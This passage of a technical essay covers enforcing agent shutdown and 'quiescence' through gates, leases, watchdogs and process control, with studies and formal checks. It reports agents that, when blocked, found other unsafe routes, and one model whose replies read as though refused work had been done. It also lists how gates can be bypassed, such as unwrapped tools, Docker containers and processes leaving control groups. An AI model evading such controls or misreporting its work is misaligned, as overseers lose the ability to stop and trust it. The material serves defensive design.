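As before, σᵢ is the execution up to point *i*, and β is any continuation. The new requirement is that the monitor could have blocked the event that makes a violation unavoidable. A rule is enforceable exactly when it meets this requirement, the empty trace obeys the rule, and a program can decide whether a finite trace still has a continuation that obeys it.

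Basin and colleagues illustrate the test with two rules about time. A monitor can enforce "No login for three time units after a failure" by refusing logins until enough clock ticks have passed. It cannot enforce "Every request must be delivered within three time units", because a clock tick causes the violation and the monitor cannot block clock ticks.

The quiescence rule resembles the login rule. Only an effect can violate it, so the gate can enforce the rule if it can prevent every effect. If there is even one type of effect the gate can't prevent, the rule is unenforceable. After a start and an end, the trace is still legal, but if the next event is an effect of that type, the gate can only record the violation.

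| Event | What a gate can do |
|---|---|
| An effect submitted to the gate | Refuse it if the task is closed |
| An effect that takes another route | At most record it |
| A click on Stop | Close the task |
| A clock tick | Refuse effects after a deadline, but not make a confirmation arrive before it |
| A remote system finishing a job it has accepted | Nothing; it could only have refused the request that started the job |

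### Where to put the block

Enforcement also requires that the gate receive every relevant action (complete mediation) and that the agent be unable to tamper with the gate. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that a rule about sending has to cover them all. Developers can try to block late effects in several places, each with different gaps.

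| Place | What it can block | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Nothing; it only makes late actions less likely | Disobedient models, and anything that runs without the model |
| A hook in the harness | A tool call before it starts | Commands already running |
| The operating system | File writes, connections and other operations by a confined process | Whether the task is still open, and work on other machines |
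| A network proxy | Traffic that passes through it | Local file changes and messages between programs on one machine |
| The provider's own service | The commit itself, whichever machine sent the request | Effects at other providers |

A hook inside the harness is easy to add, but it depends on the harness's scheduling, so effects can still leak while an action awaits approval. Khan shows that a framework that runs branches in parallel and pauses only one of them has three options. It can make the other branches wait before they change anything, let their effects leak, or require permission for each effect from a component that the parallel schedule doesn't control. A framework could include that component, but an external one works across frameworks and keeps working when they are updated.

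Operating systems and proxies usually apply fixed limits on where a program may write or connect, but enforcing quiescence requires limits that change when a task ends. A developer could extend a proxy to hold an email for approval, release it only once, and refuse it after a cancellation. The developer would then have to implement the same logic correctly as for any other gate.

The service provider is best placed to block an action at the last moment, but if an agent uses both a bank and a mail service, both must cooperate. Outsiders also can't easily check what a hosted service does. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asks for confirmation before consequential actions, but Khan could not test whether parallel actions also wait for confirmation.

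### One late effect at SoundGate

Khan stopped the leaks in the six frameworks with an external gate called SoundGate, a small Rust program that runs as a separate process. The developer wraps each tool that changes something. The wrapper submits the proposed effect to the gate and makes the external call only if the gate returns "release".

Each submission identifies the run, gives the effect a key (a name that stays the same if the framework repeats the step), and states whether the effect needs approval. The gate then works through these checks in order:

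1. If the run has been cancelled, refuse the effect (fence on cancel).
2. If the gate has already released this effect, refuse it as a duplicate (remove duplicates on replay).
3. If the user has rejected it, refuse it (reject cancels).
4. If it needs approval, hold it (hold until decided).
5. Otherwise, record it as released and let it go ahead.

The gate releases a held effect once it is approved, unless someone has already cancelled the run. Cancelling a run also discards everything the gate is holding for it.

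Suppose a user asks an agent to refund a customer. At 18:01 the agent calls the refund tool, which starts looking up the order on a worker thread. The user presses Stop at 18:02, and the harness adds the run to the gate's list of cancelled runs. The thread keeps working and submits the refund at 18:03. The gate's first check finds the run on the list and blocks the refund. The wrapper skips the call to the payment service, so no money moves, and returns a result marking the refund as not performed.

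If the thread had submitted the refund at 18:01:59, the gate would have released it, and the payment request might already have been on its way when the user pressed Stop. SoundGate can't recall a released effect, so a refund that commits at 18:02:01 would break the quiescence rule even though the gate worked as designed. Preventing this would require the provider to run another check.

The gate's ability to block duplicates depends on how the developer chooses keys. A key such as "refund, order 4417" works because a repeated step produces the same key. If the framework generates a new key for each attempt, the gate won't detect the repeat and the customer may receive two refunds. If two different refunds share a key, the gate blocks the second, which is inconvenient but visible.

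SoundGate never reopens a cancelled or closed run, and it counts the same key in two runs as two different effects. A harness could close the run when the agent asks the user a question and start a new one when the user answers, but the gate would then count a repeat of an effect from before the question as new. A version built for quiescence would need to close a task temporarily and keep a record of the effects it had already released.

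### What Khan verified

Khan checked the gate's logic with several formal tools, most of which worked on a mathematical model of the program.

| Method | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verus, a proof tool for Rust | A model that handles one request at a time | All 11 items proved |
| TLC, a model checker | Every order of events for a few runs and effects | No violation in 74.8 million states |
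| TLAPS, a proof system | The same model with any number of runs and effects | All 68 proof steps verified |
| Loom, a concurrency checker | The actual Rust code with two competing threads | No failure in three test programs |
| Randomised comparison | The actual code against the model | No difference in 12 million operations |

This work found two bugs. In one, an agent could resubmit a held effect, this time marked as needing no approval, and the gate would release it but leave the original in the queue. Approving the original later would have released the effect a second time. Khan fixed both bugs and added tests to catch them if they return.

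The proofs apply to the model, and only the last two methods connect the model to the running code. That is strong evidence for a program this small, though it still assumes that the compiler, the operating system and the storage device work correctly. Khan also sent the server 180,000 malformed messages, and none caused it to release an effect.

Khan then reran 15 faults across the six real frameworks with every effect going through SoundGate, which blocked all 15 in each of five repetitions. The wrapper took 22 lines of Python or 42 of JavaScript, and no framework's own code had to change. The frameworks still ran their branches in the wrong order, but the gate blocked the resulting effects.

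To see whether the gate also let legitimate work through, Khan ran 20 customer-service tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4o, with and without SoundGate. The gate released all 20 changes the agent submitted, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, while a typical task took more than half a minute. Success differed on eight tasks, with three succeeding only with the gate and five only without it. Khan attributes this to randomness in the model and the simulated customer, which is plausible because the gate refused nothing. But 20 tasks are too few to rule out a small effect on success, and the test approved every change immediately, so it didn't measure the time a person would take to decide.

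A gate that must survive a crash is slower, because it has to save each decision to disk before responding. With decisions saved this way, the median delay was about 7–11 milliseconds, and the gate handled up to 12,000 effects per second. After a forced shutdown and restart, it still refused duplicates and effects from cancelled runs. If the gate is unreachable, the wrapper refuses the effect, so an outage halts the agent's work but doesn't let late effects through.

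### The routes that remain open

SoundGate's guarantees hold only under complete mediation, meaning that every tool call goes through the gate. If a developer forgets to wrap one tool, that tool can act at any time without passing through the gate. Scanning the code for unwrapped calls can find some of these mistakes, but it misses calls constructed at runtime and calls inside third-party libraries.

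The operating system can close many of the remaining routes. Linux can confine a tool's process so that the gate is the only network address it can reach. Khan repeated the tests of the five Python frameworks under this restriction, and they all passed. An unwrapped tool that tried to connect elsewhere got an error, so a developer can discover a forgotten wrapper before an email is sent rather than after. But ordinary commands, such as one that downloads a software package, also fail unless the developer gives them an approved route.

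Network restrictions don't cover local channels, so an unwrapped test tool could still write a file, contact another local program through a socket, or share memory with it. A filter on system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) blocked all three. Since many tools need to write files, Khan also tested Landlock, a Linux feature that permits writing only in chosen folders.

Landlock checks which folder a process is writing to, not whether the task is still open, so a coding agent's leftover process could still change files in its permitted working folder after the task ends. The harness also has to kill that process or withdraw its write access. Khan's methods work only on Linux, and they don't protect against a process that exploits a flaw in the operating system. They also can't stop a job on another machine if the gate admitted the request that started it.

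### Checklist, instruction or gate

All this is far more work than showing the agent an accurate record of what is finished. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measured how much the extra enforcement helps. Agents managed simulated projects over 44 turns. The user requested steps out of order, cancelled one midway, and sometimes mentioned a finished step without asking for it again. The agent performed a step by writing the step's code and a new work-order number. A project counted as a success only if the agent performed every step it should have and no others.

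The researchers compared four ways of giving the agent the state of the project. It received only the conversation, an accurate checklist as well, an instruction each turn such as "already done", or that instruction backed by a gate that refused forbidden steps. These are the success rates for ten-step projects, with 128 projects in each cell:

| What the agent received | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
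|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Instruction each turn | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Instruction and gate | 98% | 95% | 98% |

In one project, the agent noted that the checklist marked a step as done, but still repeated it. Reasoning narrowed the differences, and no two neighbouring rows in that column differ significantly. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, succeeded in all 32 projects with reasoning and only the conversation to work from, when the prompt said that each step should happen once. A capable model may therefore need little help to avoid repeating work.

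The gate's design partly guarantees its high scores. Even a simple program that tried to perform every requested step would have succeeded 99% of the time behind it. The scores measure whether the gate had the right information. Success fell from 98% to 41% when the researchers introduced an average of about two errors per project into the gate's record. It also fell, from 100% to 78%, when they reworded the user's requests and the gate sometimes matched a request to the wrong step.

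A gate could lower the score on PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognise from free text when an action is due. Qwen3.6-35B scored 55% with a gate that enforced another model call's judgement, against 63% with the conversation alone. A quiescence gate avoids this problem if it relies on recorded end signals and reliable task labels. It would have the same problem if a language model had to judge whether the task was finished or which task an email belonged to.

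### The cost of blocking

Refusing a task's later effects does no harm if the task is truly complete, but it causes problems when the task stops partway through, for example because the user pressed Stop or the agent reached a step limit. Some payments first reserve money on a card and then collect it. If the gate refuses the second request, the money stays reserved. Khan recommends submitting each stage as a separate effect and requiring approval for the one that can't be undone. SoundGate can't reverse the earlier stage, which requires a system with a way to undo each step.

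A gate may also block clean-up. An agent that has rented a server or locked a database needs to delete the server or release the lock, but both are effects, so SoundGate blocks them once the run has been cancelled. The harness could do the clean-up before it reports that the agent has stopped, but the user may have pressed Stop because the agent was deleting things. It is safer for the user or operator to authorise a separate clean-up task in advance, limited to named actions such as releasing one particular lock. The agent should not be able to add to those actions, or it could relabel the rest of its work as clean-up.

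Blocking can also keep an agent from finishing an open task. Dantas and colleagues describe a τ-bench study in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When refused, the agents found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax" and caution that the finding comes from a single study that needs replication.

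Zhang, Kweon and Han had better results on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where a gate that enforced the airline's policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. The gate made no difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted forbidden changes. Blocking seems to help when forbidden actions make the task fail and the agent still has a permitted way to finish it. Under the quiescence rule, the risk that an agent will go around the gate is greatest while it waits for approval, because its unfinished work gives it a reason to try.

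Refusals can also go unnoticed. In the project experiments, the agent initially learned of a refusal only on the next turn, and in 70 of 86 refusals with Qwen3.6-35B, its reply read as though the work had been done. Notifying the agent within the same turn eliminated these false reports. After a task has ended, there may be no agent left to notify, so the harness should report the refused effect directly to the user, along with any work left half finished.

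## Watchdogs, timeouts and permissions that expire

A gate can't refuse late effects if a crash or network fault keeps the end signal from reaching it. Engineers usually handle missing messages with a timer that acts unless the message arrives first.

### A timer that expects noise

The classic version is the watchdog timer, a counter that resets the computer when it reaches zero. The running program restarts the count at regular intervals, which it can't do if it hangs. NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander reset itself several times in 1997 because a scheduling fault kept an important task from finishing on time. Each reset returned the lander to a working state, and engineers later sent it a fix.

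A watchdog timer restarts a system that has gone silent, on the assumption that it has hung. But an agent should be silent after its task ends, and activity is the fault to guard against. An ordinary watchdog would therefore restart an agent that was only waiting for its user. The restart could also resume work that the user had stopped, a risk Joshi raised. An idle agent needs a timer that takes away its permission to act.

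The most direct design is a watchdog that looks for activity when there should be none. The end signal arms it, and the next authorised start disarms it. In between, it checks at intervals for new effects, model requests and live processes. If it finds any, it kills the processes and revokes the agent's credentials. Nobody has to renew anything, but this means a crash can go unnoticed, because a crashed watchdog raises no alarms and neither does a working one when the agent is quiet. The design fails open, meaning that the agent can keep acting when the watchdog breaks. It also reacts late, so if it checks every ten seconds and the agent produces an effect every five, about two effects commit before it intervenes.

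A heartbeat works more like the pedal that a train driver must hold down to keep the brakes off. A supervisor program outside the agent tracks open tasks and sends a short message every few seconds for each one. A small guard process on the agent's machine kills the agent after several messages in a row fail to arrive. If the supervisor crashes or the network goes down, the agent stops, so the design fails closed. But if the guard crashes, nothing counts the missing messages and the agent keeps running. Linux can prevent this if the guard is the first process in an isolated group, because the kernel kills the whole group when that process exits. A guard that hangs without exiting could still leave the agent running. An ordinary watchdog timer works well for catching this, since a guard should never be silent.

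The remaining design is a lease, a permission that expires at a set time unless someone renews it. The supervisor renews it while the task is open. Once it expires, the gate blocks effects such as sending email. A leftover process may keep running, but nobody has to find and kill it to prevent these effects.

| Design | Who renews | If the supervisor or its messages fail | If the watchdog itself fails |
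|---|---|---|---|
| Activity watchdog | Nobody; the end signal arms it | Open, if the end signal is lost | Open |
| Heartbeat | The supervisor | Closed; the guard kills the agent | Open, unless the guard's exit also kills the agent |
| Lease at a gate | The supervisor | Closed; the permission lapses | Closed, unless only the gate's clock fails |

The lease is the best default if every effect has to pass through the gate. An activity watchdog is still worth running alongside it to catch effects that bypass the gate.

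### Gray and Cheriton's leases

Computers on a network keep local copies of shared files to avoid asking the server each time, but a copy goes out of date when someone else changes the file. In *Leases* (1989), Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed that the server issue each copy with a lease of a few seconds. The holder may use the copy without asking until the lease expires. Before the server changes the file, it asks every leaseholder for approval, and each one discards its copy. If a holder has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for the lease to expire before making the change, so that holder can delay everyone else by at most the length of one lease.

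Short leases were enough to eliminate most checks with the server. In Gray and Cheriton's model, a computer that reads a file *R* times a second under a lease of *t* seconds has to check with the server only 1/(1 + *Rt*) times as often as one without a lease. At the 0.864 reads a second they measured, a ten-second lease cuts these checks to about a tenth.

With an agent, the lease covers the right to commit effects. The end signal cancels it early, and expiry is the backup if that signal is lost. If the network fails between the supervisor and the gate, neither the end signal nor a renewal can get through, so the gate closes when the lease expires. If the agent's own machine checks the lease instead, the supervisor, like the file server, has to wait out the lease, plus an allowance for clock error, before it tells the user that the agent has stopped or gives the work to another agent.

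Gray and Cheriton also showed that clock errors are dangerous when the holder's clock runs slow, because the holder keeps using an expired lease, or when the server's clock runs fast, because the server stops waiting too soon. The opposite errors only cause extra messages or delay. For an agent's gate, the dangerous error is a slow clock.

Clock drift is rarely a problem if the lease states a duration. A clock that loses 100 microseconds every second stretches a 300-second lease by 0.03 seconds. A lease that states a time of day is riskier, because the clocks on the machines that issue and check it may disagree by minutes. Leases checked on a laptop can also last too long, because Linux's usual clock for measuring durations stops while the machine sleeps. If the laptop sleeps all weekend, a lease with 200 seconds left on Friday evening still has 200 seconds left on Monday morning. Linux has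 another clock that keeps counting during sleep.

The two systems need opposite handling after a restart. A file server that has lost its lease records might allow a change to a file while a client still relies on a cached copy, so Gray and Cheriton have the server wait for the longest lease it could have granted. A gate can refuse all requests until the supervisor renews the lost leases.

### When the end signal is lost

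Let *n* be a renewal and *L* the length of the lease. The rule with a lease is:

G(a → ((¬e S u) ∧ O≤L (u ∨ n)))

An effect is now allowed only if the task is open and a start or renewal occurred within the last *L* seconds. A renewal can't reopen a task that has ended, because the first condition would still be false.

Suppose the supervisor renews a 300-second lease at 18:00:00. The turn ends at 18:00:01, but the end signal never reaches the gate. A leftover process tries to commit an effect every five seconds, starting at 18:00:05. The gate admits these effects through 18:05:00, when the lease expires, and refuses them after that, so 300/5 = 60 late effects get through, whereas without the lease there would be no limit.

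Most cases fall a little below this limit. If the supervisor renews every 100 seconds, the lease has between 200 and 300 seconds left when the task ends, which allows 40 to 60 late effects. If the gate's clock lags by *ε* seconds and an effect takes up to *c* seconds to commit after the gate admits it, the limit rises to about (L + ε + c)/s, where *s* is the time between effects. For example, if the lease expires at a stated time of day and the clock that checks it is two minutes behind, it allows 420/5 = 84 late effects.

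All of this assumes that renewals stop when the task ends. Restarting a watchdog timer from a periodic interrupt is a known mistake, because the interrupt keeps firing after the main program has hung, so the watchdog never acts. A background thread that renews an agent's lease for as long as the harness is running makes the same mistake. Each renewal should depend on a fresh check that the turn is still open. If the harness never recorded the end of the turn, that check will still pass, and only a final deadline that can't be renewed automatically will close the task.

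A lease also doesn't limit how much harm the agent can do before it expires. The agent could commit all sixty of its effects in the first second, or delete an entire inbox with a single effect. Attaching a budget to each renewal, such as 20 effects, would cap the number. An action as serious as a bulk deletion needs separate approval.

### What a shorter lease costs

Shortening the lease is the obvious way to reduce late effects. The assumptions in this table are that the supervisor renews the lease after each third of its duration and that a leftover process commits one effect every five seconds.

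| Lease | Late effects, at most | Renewals per task per hour | Supervisor outage that never interrupts work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 720 | 3 | up to 40 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 60 | 36 | up to 200 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 12 | 180 | up to 40 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 6 | 360 | up to 20 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 2 | 1,080 | up to about 7 seconds |

The renewals themselves add little load. A thousand tasks with ten-second leases need 300 renewals a second. Khan's gate handled many times that number of effects per second while saving every decision, and a renewal should take no more work than an effect.

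The main drawback is interrupted work. If the supervisor takes a minute to restart after an update, no task with a 300-second lease is affected. With a 30-second lease, every open task loses its permission for at least half a minute. Under the rule above, this is a pause, so the agent can keep reasoning and its effects can go ahead once renewals resume. After an outage of several hours, though, it would be wiser to ask the user again, since the work may no longer be needed.

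An operator can choose the lease length from the longest outage it must survive and the number of late effects the operator will tolerate. To survive a 60-second restart, the lease must last at least 90 seconds, because it may have only two thirds of its time left when the outage begins. If the agent can cause one late effect every five seconds and the operator will tolerate no more than 30, the lease can last at most 150 seconds. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, the operator can give payments a short lease and file edits a longer one.

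### The shutdown timer in OpenAI's Model Spec

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) requires the model and the user to agree on a "scope of autonomy" that expires. The scope covers the sub-goals the model may pursue, the side effects it may cause, and when it must pause for approval. Each scope must have a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the model must stop acting until the user confirms a new scope. The model must also make sure that any subagents follow the same scope and respect stop requests.

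OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a structured form. Its example has fields for allowed tools, tool constraints, additional details, *latest_time* and *max_cost*. In a sample conversation about a business trip to London, the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to complete the bookings.

Unlike a lease, the timer can be extended only by a newly confirmed scope. This makes it suitable as the final deadline that a lease needs, but a poor substitute for the lease itself, because an agent that produces one effect every five seconds could produce 17,280 in 24 hours. A cost limit does little to restrict actions that cost nothing, such as sending most emails.

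The model is responsible for stopping, but it has no clock, so it can respect *latest_time* only if the harness provides the time. It also can't stop anything while it waits for a command's result or after its turn has ended. The platform's role is less clear. OpenAI says the record should "facilitate validation, enforcement, and auditing by the platform", but this doesn't commit any product to refusing calls after the deadline. OpenAI also says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

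*The LQ.AI Atlas*, the documentation of a system that runs autonomous agent sessions, describes a design closer to enforcement by a platform. Before each tool call, ordinary code rereads a halt flag from the database, checks that the tool is permitted in the current phase, and compares the projected cost with a cap if the operator has set one. *The LQ.AI Atlas* reports that in a test with a cap of a tenth of a cent, the session halted and recorded the cost cap as the reason. However, if a request to halt never reaches the database, the halt flag does not stop the next call, a weakness that a lease removes.

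OpenAI added the rules on scope in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The notes' summaries of the next three updates, up to August 2026, mention no change to the shutdown timer. A larger revision on 29 October 2026 reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The German trade site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports a new section on human oversight, under which models should remain correctable and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. KIberblick doesn't mention the timer, so its account doesn't show whether that requirement survived the revision. A duty not to evade shutdown wouldn't replace the timer, because the duty matters only when someone tries to shut the model down.

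Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), similarly asks Claude not to undermine appropriately authorised humans who act as a check on AI, for example by telling it to stop an action. It asks Claude to give this priority even when it is confident in its own reasoning. But a person can tell Claude to stop only if they know it is still working, whereas an expiring permission takes effect even if nobody has noticed a problem.

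### Stopping in the middle of a change

A lease can expire when an agent has converted only half of a database to a new format. Refusing the next step satisfies the quiescence rule but may leave the database unusable.

Control engineers face a harder version of this problem, since an aircraft can't simply stop. They use runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one that nobody can fully verify. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) set out an influential form of it. The complex controller normally runs the system, while a separate program monitors the system's state. That program switches to the simple controller before the system leaves the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still bring the system to safety.

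*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. Ferrando proposes that formal monitors guard systems driven by language models, while the models help the monitors by drafting rules and predicting what will happen next. Enforcement has to remain formal. If a model's predictions are unreliable, the monitor discards them and judges only what it has observed. Ferrando also warns that querying a language model may take too long for a monitor that must react in real time. Despite its title, the paper does not cover watchdog timers, but its division of labour suits a lease. A model could estimate that a migration needs four more minutes and request an extension, while a fixed rule decides whether to grant it.

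The conservative mode in that paper protects the monitor's verdicts but doesn't determine what should happen to the half-converted database. A software agent's natural fallback is to do nothing more, which is safe only if every point where the agent might stop is an acceptable one. The recovery region then consists of the states from which a simple program, without the model, could either leave things as they are or restore them.

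The agent can make many changes without ever leaving this region. For example, it can prepare a new version of a file beside the old one and swap them in a single step. If the lease expires before the swap, the old file is intact, and if it expires afterwards, the new one is complete. Database transactions work the same way, because the database discards an unfinished transaction when the connection closes. The gate then has to control only the swap or the commit.

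Other changes have no single decisive step. An agent that moves customers from one billing provider to another may be stopped after cancelling the old subscription but before creating the new one. The trusted controller could then be a short fixed script that either recreates the old subscription or finishes the move for that one customer. Like any clean-up after a stop, the script needs its own narrow permission, valid for a little longer than the agent's lease. It should also have a fixed number of steps, so that it doesn't become another process that keeps running after its task ends. If neither option is clearly safe, the script should change nothing and give a person the record of what the agent did.

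Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a model about to take an irreversible action should first try to limit the damage an abrupt shutdown would cause, for instance by backing up the current state, doing a dry run, and documenting how to reverse what it has done. These precautions are useful, but a model may skip them, and a user can now waive them more easily. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the 2026 version moved the control of side effects from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can. A gate could enforce the backup by blocking the first irreversible step until the backup exists.

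Before admitting the first step of a change that can't safely stop halfway, the gate can also require the lease to have more time left than the whole change should take. A 300-second lease that the supervisor renews every 100 seconds always has at least 200 seconds left in normal operation, enough for a three-minute migration. A ten-second lease is too short, so the operator must either grant that migration a longer lease or have the agent break it into smaller pieces.

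## Tool calls that outlast the task

A user asks an agent to update a website. The agent starts a script that builds and publishes the new pages, replies that the update is under way, and ends its turn. Fifty seconds later, the script replaces the live site. The user asked for this, and the agent had permission when it started the script. The replacement still violates the rule G(a → (¬e S u)) because it takes effect after the end signal.

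The harness could have avoided this by holding the turn open until the script finished, recording the script as permitted unfinished work before ending the turn, or killing the script. Each policy changes the rule differently, and all three require the harness to detect what a tool call has left running.

### Start time or commit point

One way to excuse the script is to date its effect by the start of the call. Let *s(x)* mean that tool call *x* starts, and *a(x)* that an effect of call *x* commits. The rule would then be:

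G(s(x) → (¬e S u))

The website script passes because it started while the task was open. But a script that emails one customer a minute all night would also pass if the agent launched it before its closing message. Keeping the commit point and handling unfinished calls explicitly is safer.

Holding the turn open leaves the rule for effects unchanged and restricts the end signal instead. If *d(x)* means that call *x* has finished, along with everything it started, then:

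G(e → ¬∃x (¬d(x) S s(x)))

The harness must not end the turn while any tool call is still running. But some commands never finish on their own. A development server, which shows a programmer the current version of a site, runs until someone shuts it down. The harness therefore needs a limit on how long it waits, and it has to kill the call when that limit is reached or the user presses Stop.

Permitting unfinished work adds an exception for named calls. The harness records an entry *p(x)* before the turn ends, and the effects of *x* stay legitimate for *D* seconds unless the user cancels (*c*):

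G(a(x) → ((¬e S u) ∨ (¬c S≤D p(x))))

G(p(x) → (¬e S u))

The second formula allows new entries only while the task is open, so a closed task can't extend its own permission. Each entry should name the effect as well as the call, for example "replace the live site once", because a script with general permission could do anything until the time runs out. The model shouldn't be able to write entries freely, or it could exempt all its work. The user should see the list when the turn ends, because otherwise the agent will seem to have stopped.

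The same formula applies if the harness kills the call, so any effect after the end signal is still a violation. Killing the call prevents such effects by leaving nothing behind that could cause them, but it loses work and sometimes leaves a change half-finished.

When a run is waiting for approval, Khan's clause forbids any effects from the whole run until the user decides, so even a permitted upload would have to wait. On Linux, the harness can freeze the processes and resume them after the decision, although their network connections may time out.

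### One script under three policies

Suppose the user makes the request at 0 seconds and the agent starts the script at 20. The model's closing message is ready at 40. If nothing stops it, the script replaces the live site at 90 and exits at 95. A permission lasts 120 seconds. After the harness signals a process to exit, it waits five seconds and then kills the process if it is still running.

| Time | Hold the turn open | Permit unfinished work | Kill |
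|---|---|---|---|
| 40 s | The turn stays open | The harness records *p*, then *e*; the user has control | The harness tells the script to exit |
| 45 s | The agent still shows as busy | The script is on the list of unfinished work | The harness kills the script and records *e* |
| 90 s | The live site changes; rule respected, as the task is open | The live site changes; rule respected, as the permission lasts until 160 s | Nothing happens; the old site stays up |
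| 95 s | The harness records *e* | The harness receives a finish notice | Nothing happens |

If the user presses Stop at 60 seconds, under the first policy there is still an open turn to end and a script to kill. Under the second, pressing Stop cancels the permission, so the change at 90 seconds would be a violation. To prevent it, either the harness has to kill the script or a gate has to refuse the change. Under the third, the script has already stopped running.

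If the kill at 45 seconds reaches the shell that ran the script but not the publishing program the script started, the live site still changes at 90 seconds, 45 seconds after the end signal. That change counts as a violation under the rule based on commit points but not under the rule based on start times, so dating effects by their start would hide the failed kill.

A reasonable default is to keep the turn open for work that should finish within about a minute, allow longer work if the user asked for it, and kill everything else.

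### Knowing when a call has finished

Joshi's card on long-running tools requires every call to return to the model within its timeout. If the command is still running at that point, the harness must either kill it and report that it did, or move it to the background and track it until it finishes, then report that it has. Running commands in the background requires a list of them, a notice when each one finishes, and a way to kill the current turn's commands when the user presses Stop. Stop should leave background commands from earlier turns running, so the list must record which turn started each command.

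In Crewroom, a command with a three-second timeout ran to completion anyway and held the turn open for 45 seconds. This didn't break the quiescence rule, because the turn was still open when the command took effect. It was still harmful, because a model that reads "timed out" may reasonably try again, and if the command sends an invoice, the customer gets two. Joshi saw this timeout failure in a single run and doesn't give a cause.

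A harness can also make the opposite error and show finished work as running. *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes* describes a test command that Antigravity still listed as running after the terminal had printed "49 passed in 10.45s". The user saw the same fault with three models from two companies, but never when running the commands by hand, which suggests the fault is in the harness. Luiz_Gabriel reports in *Tasks run forever, after finishing the whole purpose for them* that about a third of the agent's file searches on Windows stayed open after finding their target.

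If the harness uses a "running" label to decide when a turn may end, a stale label under the hold policy would keep the task open, and the agent permitted to act, long after the command finished. The user in the first thread also warns that the agent may start duplicates of commands that seem stuck. The harness should take *d(x)* from the operating system, which tracks which processes exist, rather than from its own label or the model's reading of the output.

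### What a kill reaches

The gentlest way to stop a tool is cooperative cancellation, in which the harness sets a flag and the tool checks it from time to time. This lets the tool close its files and stop at a safe point. Coding Crashkurse's *Task lifecycle* describes a worker that checks such a flag and is forcibly cancelled if it doesn't respond in time. But a tool that checks only between steps will finish the current step, even if that step is a payment.

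Worker threads are harder to stop from outside. Python has no supported way to kill one, because the thread might be holding a lock or halfway through changing data that other threads use. So in Khan's tests, a tool running on a worker thread could still commit its effect after being cancelled. A developer can run the tool in a separate process instead, since the operating system can end a process at any time.

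Processes can start other processes. A build command may start a package manager, which starts a compiler. If the harness kills only the command it launched, Linux gives the surviving child processes a new parent, and they keep running.

Python's tools for running commands show how easy this is to get wrong. When the `communicate` function reaches its timeout, it stops waiting but doesn't kill the command (reply to Oren, 2024, on a Python mailing list). The more convenient `run` function does kill the command and waits for it to exit, according to Python's documentation. Neither kills the command's own children. In *subprocess.run timeout does not function if shell=True and capture_output=True*, Stinner (2019) describes how a surviving child can delay the timeout on Windows. The harness kills the command and then waits for the rest of its output, but the child still holds the output channel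 open, so the wait lasts until the child exits. The timeout then neither stops the work nor returns on time, much like the one in Crewroom.

Process groups are a partial remedy on Unix systems. A process and its descendants normally share a group, and a single signal can reach the whole group. However, any process can move to a new group, and programs meant to run in the background routinely do. Groups also affect Ctrl-C, because a terminal sends the interrupt only to the foreground group. In Joshi's stop test, that group contained the harness. Joshi doesn't say whether Crewroom had put its command in a separate group. If it had, the interrupt would not have reached the command.

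Linux control groups are more reliable. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) describes them as a way to organise processes into a hierarchy. New processes start in their parent's control group and can't leave just by changing their process group. Brauner (2021) documented a `cgroup.kill` file for each group. Writing "1" to it kills every process in the group and in all groups below it. This includes processes being started at that moment, which a harness could miss if it listed the processes and killed them one by one.

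A harness could give each task a Linux control group and each tool call a subgroup inside it. It could then kill one call without interrupting a permitted upload, or kill the whole task at once. Linux also reports when a group and all its subgroups have no running processes, which supplies most of *d(x)*.

| Method | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a flag | Code that checks the flag | Code that never checks, and the step already in progress |
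| Killing one process | That process and all its threads | Its children |
| Signalling a process group | Every process still in the group, unless it ignores the signal | Processes that moved to another group |
| Killing a control group | Every process in the group and below it | Work that a service outside the group does on request, and other machines |

The last gap is common in practice. If an agent uses Docker to start a container, Docker's background service creates the container outside the agent's control group, so killing the group leaves it running. An agent with administrator rights could also move its own processes out of the group.

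Configuration can also undo the benefit. When a service stops, systemd, which manages services on most Linux systems, can kill the service's whole control group or only its main process. The systemd manual marks the second option "not recommended!" Control groups exist only on Linux, so a desktop agent for Windows or macOS needs another method.

### Cancelling a job on another machine

When a tool runs on someone else's server, the harness can only ask the server to stop.

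Many agents connect to outside tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's *Tasks* extension lets a server answer a tool call with a task ID instead of a result. The harness then checks the job's status at intervals. The status is "working" or "input_required" until it becomes "completed", "failed" or "cancelled", which are final.

The harness can request cancellation at any time, and the server must acknowledge the request. The acknowledgement confirms only that the server received the request, because under the specification a server "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The status may stay at "working" after the acknowledgement, and may later change to "completed" if the job finishes before the server stops it.

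In an earlier version, the server replied to a cancel request with the job's current state. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) replaces that reply with an empty acknowledgement because a separate worker often decides later whether to stop, so the state in the reply would usually match what the next status check would show. This is more accurate, but a harness that displays "stopped" when the acknowledgement arrives will mislead the user.

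Two other parts of the specification are easy to misread:

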